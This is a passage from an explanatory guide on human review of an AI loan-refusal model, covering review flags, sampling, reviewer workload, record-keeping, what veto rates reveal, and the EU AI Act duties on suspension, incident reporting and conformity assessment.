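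For loan refusals, it seems worthwhile to have the reviewer record a provisional view before seeing the score. She reads the evidence and selects "grant", "refuse" or "unsure", and then the software shows her the score. It keeps her first answer, but she can still change her mind. If this adds thirty seconds per file, it takes about 17 hours a month for all 2,000 refusals. A lender that can't spare the time could do it for one file in ten.

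### Six kinds of flag

A flag is a specific reason the reviewer should not simply accept the recommendation. For each kind of flag, the table gives an example from the lender and a suitable response.

| Flag | Example | Response in this case | Who else should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing data | The file shows a salary of €290 instead of €2,900 | Correct the figure and change the result; return the file for evidence if the true figure is unknown | The data team, if it happens again |
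| Case outside the intended use | A farmer earns most of her income in one month, and the model was built for monthly salaries | Block, and decide without the score | Head of credit |
| Output that nobody can explain or corroborate | The model's only reason is "transaction pattern", and the statements look normal | Block, and decide on the documents | Validation team |
| Breach of law or policy | The model lowers a score because of payments to a clinic | Block, and escalate | Compliance officer and data protection officer |
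| Disproportionate effect on the person | A carer will lose the car she needs to take her son to dialysis | Change the terms if the lending criteria allow it | Head of credit, if the criteria are the problem |
| Signs of malfunction | Three unrelated applicants have identical scores and blank income fields | Block all three, and ask for the system to be stopped | Head of credit |

People often spot data errors because the result is absurd. The Dutch draft mentions a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, and an address field that is blank because the person's home address is protected. A salary of €290 stands out, but €2,400 entered instead of €2,900 looks plausible, so the reviewer has to compare even reasonable-looking figures with the payslip.

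Recognizing a case outside the system's intended use takes a different kind of knowledge, because the file may contain no errors. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the answers. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which get worse when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. The hiring manager's remedy is to ignore the score and assess the applicant independently. The score might still be right, but the manager has no good reason to rely on it. At the lender, recognizing such a case again depends on what the software firm has disclosed about its testing.

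Reviewers could easily overuse the third flag. Few can follow every calculation in a model that weighs forty factors, so a reviewer who blocked every output she couldn't fully explain would block them all. A more workable test is whether the documents support the result. If the bank statements show that the applicant already misses her loan payments, the reviewer can confirm the refusal on that basis, even without knowing what "transaction pattern" means.

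A reviewer's own judgment can also be hard to explain. In another Dutch example, an assessor interviews a job applicant and concludes that he lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has given him a 9 based on his cover letter. The assessor may doubt her judgment because the number looks more precise. The interview is probably better evidence than the letter, and she can make her view easier to defend by writing down what the applicant said.

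A reviewer who suspects a breach of the law can block the refusal without proving the breach. She only needs to say what worries her. The refusal letter can wait a day or two while the compliance officer works out whether the lender may use payments to a clinic in this way.

Disproportionate effect is the most difficult flag, since the data may be correct and the refusal lawful. A lender does not help the carer by giving her a loan she can't repay. The reviewer may be able to offer a smaller loan or a longer term, but if nothing fits the criteria, the reviewer has to confirm the refusal and can still report that the criteria produce a harsh result. I would not let reviewers go further on sympathy alone, because applicants with the same income would get different answers depending on who read their file.

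A malfunction can look like an ordinary data error to a reviewer who sees only one file. One blank income field may mean the applicant forgot to fill it in, while twenty since yesterday's software update probably mean the update broke something. Reviewers therefore need to know when the lender changes the model. The EDPS also recommends reconsidering the whole oversight procedure after an update, because it can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

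One file can contain several problems to flag. The car buyer's case involved a false break in employment and a breach of policy, and other people returning from leave may have the same problem. The reviewer should grant her loan immediately and report the wider problem separately, so that she doesn't have to wait for someone to repair the model.

### What happens after a flag

Blocking a refusal is the quickest response, but it leaves the application undecided. The reviewer can change the result herself if she has enough evidence; otherwise, she should return the file with a precise question, such as "Is the €1,400 payment in March salary or a gift?" A general request for "further proof of income" is likely to produce another three months of statements that don't answer the question.

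The lender also needs to decide what happens if the applicant does not reply. Suppose she has fourteen days, and on the fifteenth the software sends the original refusal, which is based on information the reviewer has already found unreliable. It would be better to return the file to the reviewer, who can decide on the available evidence or close the application as incomplete.

Other work can continue while a question is escalated. The compliance officer should receive the disputed file, the reviewer's concern and any similar cases the reviewer remembers. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found that formally designating two overseers created a risk that neither would feel responsible. The lender can reduce this risk by naming the person who must answer the reviewer and setting a deadline for the answer.

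A reviewer who wants the system stopped must ask the head of credit, who can suspend the model. AESIA recommends that an organisation be able to deactivate a system immediately and have a business continuity plan. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests a fallback such as manual processing for an agreed period while developers fix the fault. Deciding all 10,000 of the lender's monthly applications by hand, at fifteen minutes each, would take 2,500 hours. Two reviewers can't do this, so the lender's plan would have to include borrowed staff, delays, or a temporary limit on new applications.

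### What one file cannot show

A reviewer cannot tell from one application whether the model treats groups of people differently. Reading all 2,000 recommended refusals may not be enough either. Suppose 1,100 of them concern women and 900 concern men. If 5,000 women and 5,000 men applied, the model recommends refusing 22% of women and 18% of men. If 5,500 women and 4,500 men applied, it recommends refusing 20% of each. The reviewer never sees the accepted applications, so they cannot tell which of these is true.

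Different refusal rates for men and women also don't prove unfair treatment, because the women who applied might have asked for larger loans relative to their income. Reviewers have to compare applicants in similar financial positions and check how often the model wrongly refuses people in each group. Equal refusal rates can hide a problem too, if the model wrongly refuses many creditworthy women and wrongly accepts an equal number of women who can't repay.

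This work needs aggregate data. In the hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, a technician watches for shifts in different groups' scores, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported difference is a fairness problem. The lender's validation team and compliance officer could divide the work the same way.

The case reviewer can still help by labelling the errors she finds. If she selects "parental leave" from a list each time the model misreads it, a colleague can count forty such files in a minute. If she describes each case in her own words, the colleague may have to read 2,000 notes and will miss those that say "maternity" or "at home with baby". The count can reveal a problem, but a low count doesn't rule one out, because it covers only the errors that reviewers noticed.

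### Every case, a sample, or only the close ones

The lender could review every refusal, a random sample, or only those that meet a threshold, such as a score close to the cut-off. The table is based on three assumptions: each file takes fifteen minutes to review, 600 refusals have scores close to the cut-off, and those 600 include 120 of the 200 wrong refusals.

| Method | Files read | Hours | Wrong refusals in the files read | Wrong refusals sent unread |
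|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every refusal | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Random 10% | 200 | 50 | About 20 | About 180 |
| Scores close to the cut-off | 600 | 150 | 120 | 80 |

The last two methods don't turn refusals that no one has read into human decisions. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) calls for the human to apply its criteria to every decision about a person and describes ad hoc spot checks as insufficient. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many.

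Reviewing everything can be unpleasant, however. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or making sure that borderline cases received a fair grade. The participants were reporting how the work felt, which doesn't establish that people who concentrate on borderline cases catch more errors. The time limit would also have made any thorough check difficult.

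It makes sense to review scores close to the cut-off for errors of judgment, because a small change could reverse the result, but this can miss obvious data errors. If someone enters a salary of €290 instead of €2,900, the score will probably fall far below the cut-off, and if the rule flags only close scores, the refusal will go out without review.

Organisations can also focus their reviews on the wrong side of the threshold. In the ICO's recruitment report, some employers' managers barely looked at low-scoring candidates and spent most of their time on higher-scoring ones, who needed the least protection.

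A random sample finds fewer errors than the other methods, but it is the only way to estimate how many there are without much work. If reviewers find 20 wrong refusals in a random sample of 200, the lender can estimate that 10% of all its refusals are wrong, give or take about four percentage points. That is roughly 120 to 280 people wrongly refused each month. The close cases can't provide this estimate because they are not typical.

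The EDPS gives a 10% sample of decision logs as an example, and wants it to contain both positive and negative outcomes. For the lender, that would be 1,000 of its 10,000 decisions, or 250 hours of work if each took as long as a full review. A smaller sample would be more realistic. Such an audit would include some of the 8,000 acceptances that reviewers otherwise never see, but it does not replace a review before the decision takes effect. If the lender can't review every refusal, it should probably review the close cases and a random sample of the rest.

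### How many files a reviewer can handle

If a better screen and fewer telephone calls reduce the average review from 20 minutes to 15, reviewing the 2,000 refusals takes 500 hours a month instead of 667. Suppose the lender has two reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for files after training, meetings and breaks. Their combined 240 hours allow 7.2 minutes per case.

Reviewers who have about half the usual time may cut some steps much more than others. Suppose a normal review takes two minutes to check that the file is in order, six to read the documents, two to read the output, two to compare them, and three to choose a response and write the reasons. The software won't close the file until the reviewer has opened the output and filled in the reasons. If she spends the usual seven minutes on the file check, the output and the form, she has twelve seconds left to read the documents and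 compare them with the output, but her record will still look complete.

The Dutch authority says there is no ideal amount of time because it depends on context. Fifteen minutes is therefore not a legal standard, and the lender should time a few dozen ordinary files before it sets any target. In its draft, the authority also warns against requiring assessors to make a certain number of decisions a day. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift. A reviewer with six hours a day for files can read 24 at fifteen minutes each, but each of the lender's two reviewers would have to read 50 a day to clear the queue in twenty working days.

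Something has to give way, and the lender should choose what:

- **Staff costs.** The work needs 4.2 reviewers, so the lender could hire two more and a part-timer.
- **Coverage.** Two reviewers can examine 960 files properly. The other 1,040 refusals are then solely automated, and the lender needs an exception in the EU or the safeguards in the UK.
- **Waiting time.** The lender could hold every refusal until somebody has read it. The queue would grow by 1,040 files a month, and after three months a new applicant would wait more than three months for an answer.
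- **The number of refusals.** The lender could accept 1,040 more applicants without review. On the figures in this example, it should have refused about nine in ten of them.

Waiting is probably the worst choice for applicants who urgently need money, and accepting everyone would lead many people into debts they can't repay. A UK lender may also be able to leave refusals that only apply a fixed rule, such as a minimum age, out of the review. If there were 400 of these, reviewing the remaining 1,600 would take 400 hours. Four reviewers would have 480 hours, leaving 80 for returned files, a sample of acceptances, and the "cool-down" periods that the EDPS recommends after especially demanding decisions. An EU regulator might not treat fixed-rule refusals the same way.

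If the lender sends refusals automatically after 48 hours, it may not notice that it has too few reviewers, because unreviewed letters go out instead of building up in the queue.

### What the record should contain

Some laws require records of human review, but a lender would need them anyway to find its own mistakes. AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the one the person took. Without a record of the proposal, nobody can later tell whether the reviewer accepted it or changed it. The ICO's audit toolkit adds the reasons for an override and the considerations behind the final decision.

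The software can fill in the model version, the score, the times and the list of documents the reviewer opened. This saves work, but opening a document doesn't prove that she read it. Her notes are better evidence of that if they mention something she could only have learned from the file. She should refer to sensitive documents by name and not copy their contents into the record, because more people may be able to see it.

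If the lender later trains the model on reviewers' decisions, the model may learn their mistakes, and the ICO warns that human review can introduce errors in this way. The toolkit therefore recommends a process for re-checking reviewers' decisions, for example "if there is one rogue human reviewer". The lender can do this only if it can find every case that reviewer handled and mark the decisions it has since overturned.

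The sample record below shows the review of the car buyer's application. The software filled in the first five entries, and the reviewer wrote the rest in about three minutes.

| Entry | Completed record |
|---|---|
| Case | 27-00418; personal loan of €9,000 over 36 months |
| Reviewer | T. Hendriks, case reviewer; no earlier part in this case |
| Time | 12 January 2027, 10:04 to 10:20; 9th file of the day, maximum 24 |
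| System's proposal | Refuse; score 54, cut-off 60; model version 3.2 |
| Main reasons given by the model | Average income of €2,150 a month; five-month break in employment |
| Evidence read | Application; bank statements and payslips, January to December 2026 |
| View before seeing the output | Grant |
| Known limits of the model | Software firm's notes do not mention parental leave |
| Comparison with the evidence | Payslips show parental leave from January to May and a salary of €2,900 since June. The contract did not end. Total loan repayments of €500 are 17% of current salary; the limit is 20%. |
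| Flags | Wrong data (employment break); breach of policy (income calculation); possible malfunction |
| Label for counting | Parental leave |
| Response | Changed from refuse to grant |
| Reasons | Lending policy requires current salary for applicants who have returned to work. On that figure she meets the criteria. |
| Message to applicant | Loan approved. We corrected an error in how our system read your employment history. |
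| Escalation | Reported to head of credit and compliance officer at 10:22. Third similar file this week. Asked for a check of all refusals involving parental leave since version 3.2. Reply due 13 January. |
| Later changes to this decision | None |

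## What a veto establishes and what it leaves undecided

The reviewer in the sample record vetoed a refusal and also granted the loan. If the lender had given her only a veto, the applicant would still have been waiting for a decision on the car loan. A veto establishes that one recommended decision will not take effect, for the reason given in the record. People often read more into it, particularly when they want to blame or defend the model.

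### One veto

A veto does not show that the system is defective. If an applicant mistypes her salary as €290 and the model recommends refusing her, the reviewer should block the refusal, but the model has done what the software firm built it to do. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on reporting serious incidents, treats a system as malfunctioning if it does not work as intended or falls short of the performance its provider has stated. Suppose the software firm's documentation puts the share of wrong refusals at up to 12%. The lender's 10% is within that range, so a wrong refusal could be an ordinary error by a model that works as described. But the Commission also lists misclassifications among its examples of "incidents or malfunctions", so the draft does not give a clear test, and no one can tell from a single file whether the system is defective.

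When a reviewer vetoes a decision, the opposite decision may also be wrong. For example, a reviewer may block a loan refusal because the applicant's bank statements are missing. If the statements later show that she has stopped paying her other loans, the lender will refuse her after all. A lender whose software turned every vetoed refusal into an approval would lend to people whose files were merely incomplete.

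A veto on legal grounds does not show that anyone broke the law. The reviewer who objects to the model's use of payments to a clinic leaves the compliance officer, and perhaps a court, to decide whether that use was lawful. Stopping the loan refusal does not settle this, because the lender may have breached data protection law merely by analysing the payments.

The absence of a veto establishes even less. A reviewer who confirms one refusal has not judged the other 1,999, or the 8,000 acceptances she never sees. If the software sends letters after 48 hours unless a reviewer intervenes, nobody may have opened the file. A manager who tells the board that reviewers "approved the model" 1,790 times last month is counting decisions about individual applicants, and may be including cases that nobody reviewed.

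### The ground for a veto

What the lender should do next depends on why the reviewer blocked the refusal.

| Ground | Example | Next step | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The file includes another customer's debt | Correct the file, decide again and find out how the debt got there | Whether the applicant qualifies on the right figures |
| Law | The model seems to use payments to a clinic | Get an answer from the compliance officer before relying on the score | Whether the lender broke the law, in this case or earlier ones |
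| Policy | The model averages income over parental leave, contrary to lending policy | Apply the policy and look for similar files | Whether the policy is a good one |
| Insufficient evidence | A self-employed applicant's tax return is missing | Ask for the tax return | Whether the refusal was right all along |

A veto on a point of law can affect the most people, because if the compliance officer agrees with the reviewer, the lender also has to look at applicants it has already refused on the same ground. A factual error may affect only the applicant whose case is under review.

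Vetoes for insufficient evidence are the easiest to neglect, because everyone can agree with them and still do nothing. A loan applicant, for example, is then left without a loan or a refusal to contest.

If a reviewer has two grounds for a veto, she should record both. Otherwise a colleague may correct the salary, grant the loan and close the file without anyone answering the legal question.

### What the veto rate leaves out

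The veto rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers block. Suppose the lender's reviewers are somewhat less accurate than the one in the earlier comparison of one reviewer with two, and get these results in a month:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Correct refusals | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |
| Total | 210 | 1,790 | 2,000 |

Reviewers veto 210 of the 2,000 refusals, or 10.5%, and 120 of those vetoes (57%) are correct. Of the 1,790 refusals that pass, 80 are still wrong, or 4.5%. Without review, 10% would have been wrong, so the reviewers cut the error rate among refusals that stand by more than half, but they also veto 90 correct refusals.

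If the lender's software blocked 210 refusals at random, its veto rate would also be 10.5%, but it would catch only about 21 wrong refusals, and 10% of the letters sent would still be wrong. The reviewers do almost six times better than chance at the same veto rate.

The veto rate is especially misleading when it is close to the model's error rate. If an audit finds that about 10% of recommended refusals are wrong, a manager who sees a veto rate of 10.5% may conclude that the reviewers catch nearly every error, even though they miss 80 wrong refusals and veto 90 correct ones.

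A low veto rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the software firm improves the model until only 20 of the 2,000 refusals are wrong, and careful reviewers block 18 of those and 20 correct ones. That makes 38 vetoes, a rate of 1.9%, and two wrong refusals get through. If the model still produces 200 wrong refusals, and exhausted reviewers block 20 of them and 18 correct ones, the rate is the same but 180 wrong refusals get through.

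Checking whether the vetoes were correct does little to distinguish the two teams. The exhausted reviewers are right in 20 of their 38 vetoes and the careful ones in only 18, because a better model leaves them fewer mistakes to find. The lender has to examine the refusals that nobody blocked, by rereading a random sample or planting known errors.

The 57% can also understate how well the reviewers did. Suppose they made 70 of the 210 vetoes because evidence was missing, and 50 of those applicants turned out not to qualify. The table counts these 50 vetoes as mistakes, although the reviewers were right to ask for the evidence before the lender decided. Of the other 140 vetoes, 100 (71%) were correct. It is better to record separately whether the reviewer had good grounds and what the lender eventually decided.

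In a 2019 post summarised by Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, the ICO suggested telling reviewers roughly how often the system could be wrong. If about one refusal in ten is wrong, 30 typical refusals would all be correct only about 4% of the time. A reviewer who knows the error rate can therefore see that something is odd if she has read 30 files and blocked none. But the lender should not turn the rate into a target, because a reviewer with a 10% quota could meet it by blocking every tenth file.

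The ICO also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output. Both conditions matter because a reviewer who agrees with a good model 98% of the time may be doing excellent work, and her notes on individual files are the best way to show it.

### When repeated vetoes call for an investigation

Vetoes are more informative when the lender groups them by reason. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 refusals concern applicants who recently took parental leave, and reviewers correctly block 40 of those refusals because the model misread the leave. They block 170 of the other 1,900. The veto rate is then 40% for applicants who recently took parental leave and about 9% for everyone else, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate of 10.5%.

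The 40 vetoes also suggest that reviewers missed other cases. If they catch this error 60% of the time, the same rate as for wrong refusals generally, the model made it about 67 times and about 27 people were wrongly refused. Repairing the model alone would not help those 27 people, so someone also has to reread the refusals that reviewers approved.

Three similar vetoes in a week seem enough to justify spending an hour looking for the cause. It may be the model, a faulty data feed, an unclear policy, or one reviewer who has misunderstood the policy. Suspending the model automatically whenever the veto rate reached, say, 15% would be a worse rule. The rate also rises when reviewers become more careful, and a manager who wants to keep the model running could lower the rate by discouraging vetoes, as some Polish managers did.

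A single veto is sometimes enough to identify a fault that affects many people. If one file shows that the model lowers scores for payments to a clinic, it probably does so for everyone with such payments. A sudden fall in vetoes also needs an explanation, because the software firm may have repaired the fault or the reviewers may have grown tired of reporting it.

### When the lender must suspend the system

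The European Commission's text of *Article 26* of the AI Act requires the deployer to monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use and to pass information to the provider where relevant. Article 26(5) adds stronger duties once the deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The deployer must then suspend use of the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, which is the national regulator for these systems.

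A reason to consider something is less than proof, so the lender could not keep the model running while it reread every old refusal. A mistyped salary would not meet the test. Forty vetoes with a common cause probably would meet it if most of the people affected were women, because the error could amount to sex discrimination. The lender's power to hold only refusals gives it a day to find out more. After that, the hold would probably not be enough, because the article requires the lender to suspend "the use of that system".

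The duty to suspend covers risks from using the system according to its instructions. If the vetoes show that staff are scoring farmers with a model whose instructions exclude seasonal income, the issue is instead the lender's duty under Article 26(1) to take measures to ensure that staff follow the instructions.

If EU financial services law governs a financial institution's internal arrangements, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty. The exemption refers only to monitoring, so an institution would be unwise to assume that it also removes the duties to inform and suspend.

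Article 26 applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, the act covers high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so many older systems may remain exempt for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The lender was already using version 3.2 of its model in January 2027, so neither it nor the software firm might owe these duties until someone substantially redesigns the model. Both companies therefore have a reason to prefer small repairs. Data protection and equality law apply to the old model in the meantime.

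### When someone must report a serious incident

Suspending a system and reporting an incident have different triggers. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. For a lender, the relevant harm in the definition is infringement of EU-law obligations intended to protect fundamental rights.

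In its draft guidance, the European Commission limits that last category to infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a credit scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or whose names come from a certain region. The draft also describes a wrong credit score that leads to a loan being denied as an indirect cause of harm. On this reading, a human signature on the refusal does not break the causal link between the system and the harm, but a single wrong refusal would not normally be reportable.

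A serious incident requires harm, and an applicant whose refusal the reviewer stopped may have suffered none beyond a delay. Whether a serious incident occurred therefore depends mainly on what happened to the 27 people whose refusals went out. If a lender considered only serious incidents, the regulator might not learn of a dangerous fault because good reviewers had stopped its effects. The duty to suspend partly fills this gap, since it depends on what the system may do as well as what it has already done.

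The draft does not specify how many people count as "a large scale." If ten similar lenders use the same model, twenty-seven a month at each adds up to 270. The software firm can see that total only if the lenders report their vetoes, which is a good reason for a lender to report a pattern early.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider makes the formal report. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a copy of the provision, these are the latest dates for the report, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

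| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including most rights infringements | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A rights infringement can count as widespread if, for example, the same provider causes it in at least three member states at once. The software firm might therefore have two days to report it, instead of the fifteen it would have for a purely local fault. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. If the lender cannot reach the software firm, Article 73 applies to the lender, with the necessary adjustments.

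After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft mentions software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as examples. The lender would want version 3.2 repaired quickly, but the software firm would have to tell the authorities first and should keep a copy of the faulty version.

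In areas such as credit scoring, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only rights infringements. A bank that built its own model may benefit from this, but wrong refusals are most likely to cause rights infringements, which it would still have to report.

Sources disagree about when this duty starts. The copy of Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not expressly postpone the article. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a web page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. The later date makes more sense because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until then. In August 2026, the central bank still listed the Commission's guidance as a draft.

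### Vetoes as evidence in a dispute

Suppose the lender refuses a man on 20 February 2027 because of a "break in employment" that was really parental leave. He later learns that a reviewer had reported the same error to the head of credit on 12 January. Her veto shows that the lender had known about the problem for more than five weeks, so it can hardly claim that the mistake was unforeseeable. The record may also help establish when the lender first had reason to suspend the model. He still needs his payslips to show that the lender was wrong to refuse him, because the veto does not prove that.

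The lender can also cite its 210 vetoes in a month in its defence, as some evidence that reviewers have real authority and use it. Uber could not show as much in Amsterdam. The man can reply that those vetoes helped other people. Only the record of his own case can show whether anyone examined it.

Lawyers may worry that a reviewer who writes "illegal discrimination" has made an admission on the lender's behalf. But telling reviewers to write less would leave the compliance officer with too little to investigate. It is better to ask reviewers to write down what they saw and what worried them, such as "Score fell after payments to a clinic. May we use these?" The compliance officer can then record the answer. An unanswered question will look worse in court than the reviewer's suspicion.

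Applicants can probably obtain the notes on their own files. In 2017, the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's comments on a loan application seem similar. But applicants cannot use their right of access to read other people's files, so they may need a court or a regulator to uncover the pattern across files. Under the amended Article 77 of the EU AI Act, bodies that enforce equality law can request documents created under the Act from the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for them where necessary.

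The records may no longer exist by then. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and financial institutions must keep them with their other regulatory records. This minimum may not cover a reviewer's written reasons, because they are not an automatic log. If the lender deleted everything after six months, the record from 12 January would disappear in July. The lender should keep the reasons for as long as an applicant could bring a claim and then delete them, because data protection law does not allow it to keep them indefinitely.

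### When vetoes favour some applicants

Reviewers can introduce a bias that the model does not have. Suppose half of the 2,000 refused applicants speak the local language fluently and half do not. The model wrongly refuses 100 people in each group, but reviewers are quicker to telephone the fluent speakers and find their explanations easier to follow.

| Applicants | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals blocked | Correct refusals blocked | Veto rate | Wrong refusals sent |
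|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 100 of 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 14% | 20 |
| Less fluent | 100 of 1,000 | 40 | 30 | 7% | 60 |

The totals are still 120 correct vetoes and 90 mistaken ones, so the monthly report would look the same. But the less fluent applicants now receive three times as many wrong refusals, even though the model treated them no worse. The fluent speakers also benefit more from mistaken vetoes, at least if reviewers then grant those loans.

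Veto rates can differ between groups even when reviewers are unbiased. If the model had wrongly refused 50 fluent applicants and 150 less fluent ones, reviewers who caught 60% of the errors in each group would have blocked 30 and 90. Their vetoes would have cut the gap in wrong refusals between the groups from 100 to 40. The lender therefore has to compare how often reviewers catch wrong refusals in each group and how many still reach applicants, which requires rereading some of the refusals that reviewers let through.

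The lender may need sensitive data to check for bias, for example to compare ethnic groups. The Digital Omnibus exceptionally allows deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The work must strictly require it, and other data, including anonymised data, must not be enough. Deployers must protect the data, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and not pass it to anyone else, so the lender could not send the file to the software firm. This permission does not oblige the lender to look for bias, although the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting it.

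It is less clear whether this permission covers bias in the reviewers' own decisions. The regulation refers especially to systems whose outputs influence later inputs, so the lender would have a better argument if it trained the next model on those decisions. The new model could then learn to favour fluent speakers as well. The lender could start with sex and age, which it probably already has on file and which the GDPR does not treat as sensitive data.

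## Vetoes, certification and authorisation to deploy

When the lender's reviewers block a refusal, they don't decide whether the software firm may sell the model or whether the lender may use it. The software firm must show that the model meets the legal requirements for its kind of product, a step loosely called certification. The lender's board must authorise deployment. The table compares both steps with a veto, using the EU rules that will apply to credit scoring from December 2027.

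| | Veto | Certification | Authorisation to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | One recommended refusal | The model, for the purpose the software firm intends | The lender's use of the model for a stated purpose |
| Who acts | A case reviewer | The software firm; for some other systems, an outside assessor | The lender's board |
| When | Before the refusal takes effect | Before the model goes on the market, and again after a substantial modification | Before staff start using the model, and again if the purpose or risks change |
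| Standard applied | Lending criteria, the law and the evidence in the file | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The law, and the amount of risk the board will accept |
| Legal effect | The refusal does not take effect | With the declaration, marking and registration, the firm may sell the model in the EU | Staff may use the model within the board's limits |
| Duration | Until someone decides the application | No fixed end if the firm assesses itself; up to four years, renewable, for an outside assessor's certificate | As long as the board chooses, such as a year |
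| Who can reverse it | The senior underwriter, with written reasons | A regulator can order the model off the market; an outside assessor can withdraw its own certificate | The board; the head of credit or the chief operating officer can suspend the model |

### From assessment to CE marking

For a credit-scoring model, the software firm carries out the conformity assessment itself. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under point 5 of Annex III of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 follow a procedure called internal control, which "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an outside assessor approved by a national authority. The marked-up copy of the act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus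 left this rule unchanged.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out three checks the software firm must make. The firm must verify that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, meets the requirements of Article 17. It must examine the technical documentation to see whether the model meets the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It must also verify that it designed and developed the model as the documentation describes.

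Nobody outside the firm has to repeat this assessment before the model goes on sale, and a firm that wants to sell a model has a reason to judge it favourably. But the firm also knows the model better than anyone, and requiring notified bodies to assess every credit score and recruitment tool could create a long queue. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems later, but must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

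After the assessment, Article 47 requires the software firm to sign an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the model and states that it meets the requirements. By drawing up the declaration, the firm assumes responsibility for compliance. It must keep the declaration up to date and available to the authorities for ten years after the model goes on the market. Self-assessment doesn't produce a certificate, so the seller has no "AI Act certificate" to give a lender that asks for one.

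The firm then adds the CE marking under Article 48. Software that customers use online gets a digital marking that they must be able to reach easily through the interface, a machine-readable code or similar means. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the marking. A credit-scoring model will normally have no number, so the lender can infer that the seller assessed its own product. The firm must also register itself and the model in an EU database. Public authorities must register their use of such systems too, but private lenders do not have to.

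A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if only the firm's existing customers will use the new version. If the firm designed and assessed the model only for personal loans, it would probably need a new assessment before using the model to score mortgage applications, because that would change the model's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

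### When an outside assessor takes part

Notified bodies matter most for biometric systems, which come under point 1 of Annex III. A provider of face-matching software can choose between internal control and a notified body only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are technical standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, and common specifications are what the Commission adopts in their place. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, it must use a notified body. For software intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

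A credit-scoring software firm can assess its own model even when it has no harmonised standard to follow. It loses only the legal presumption that a model built to the standard meets the requirements. This is a little strange, because the act requires biometric providers to use an outside assessor when there is no agreed way of checking their products.

The law on a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, sets the assessment procedure for AI in that product. The Digital Omnibus added that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessor merely because the product contains a high-risk AI safety component. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. For products containing AI, they can do this only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

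A notified body's certificate is valid for up to four years for systems listed in Annex III and up to five for regulated products. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it by the notified body's deadline, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, whichever is proportionate, and give reasons. The provider can appeal. A self-assessed system has no such certificate, so regulators have to find the problem themselves or learn of it from someone else.

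### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

The software firm might advertise that it holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. In the standard, an AI management system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to manage its work on AI. An independent certification body audits the organisation against the standard.

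An auditor could ask whether the lender has a procedure for testing models before use, who is responsible for that procedure and whether staff follow it. The auditor would not decide whether the model scores people accurately or whether a particular applicant should have received the loan. A well-run organisation can still buy a poor model, although it should notice the model's faults sooner.

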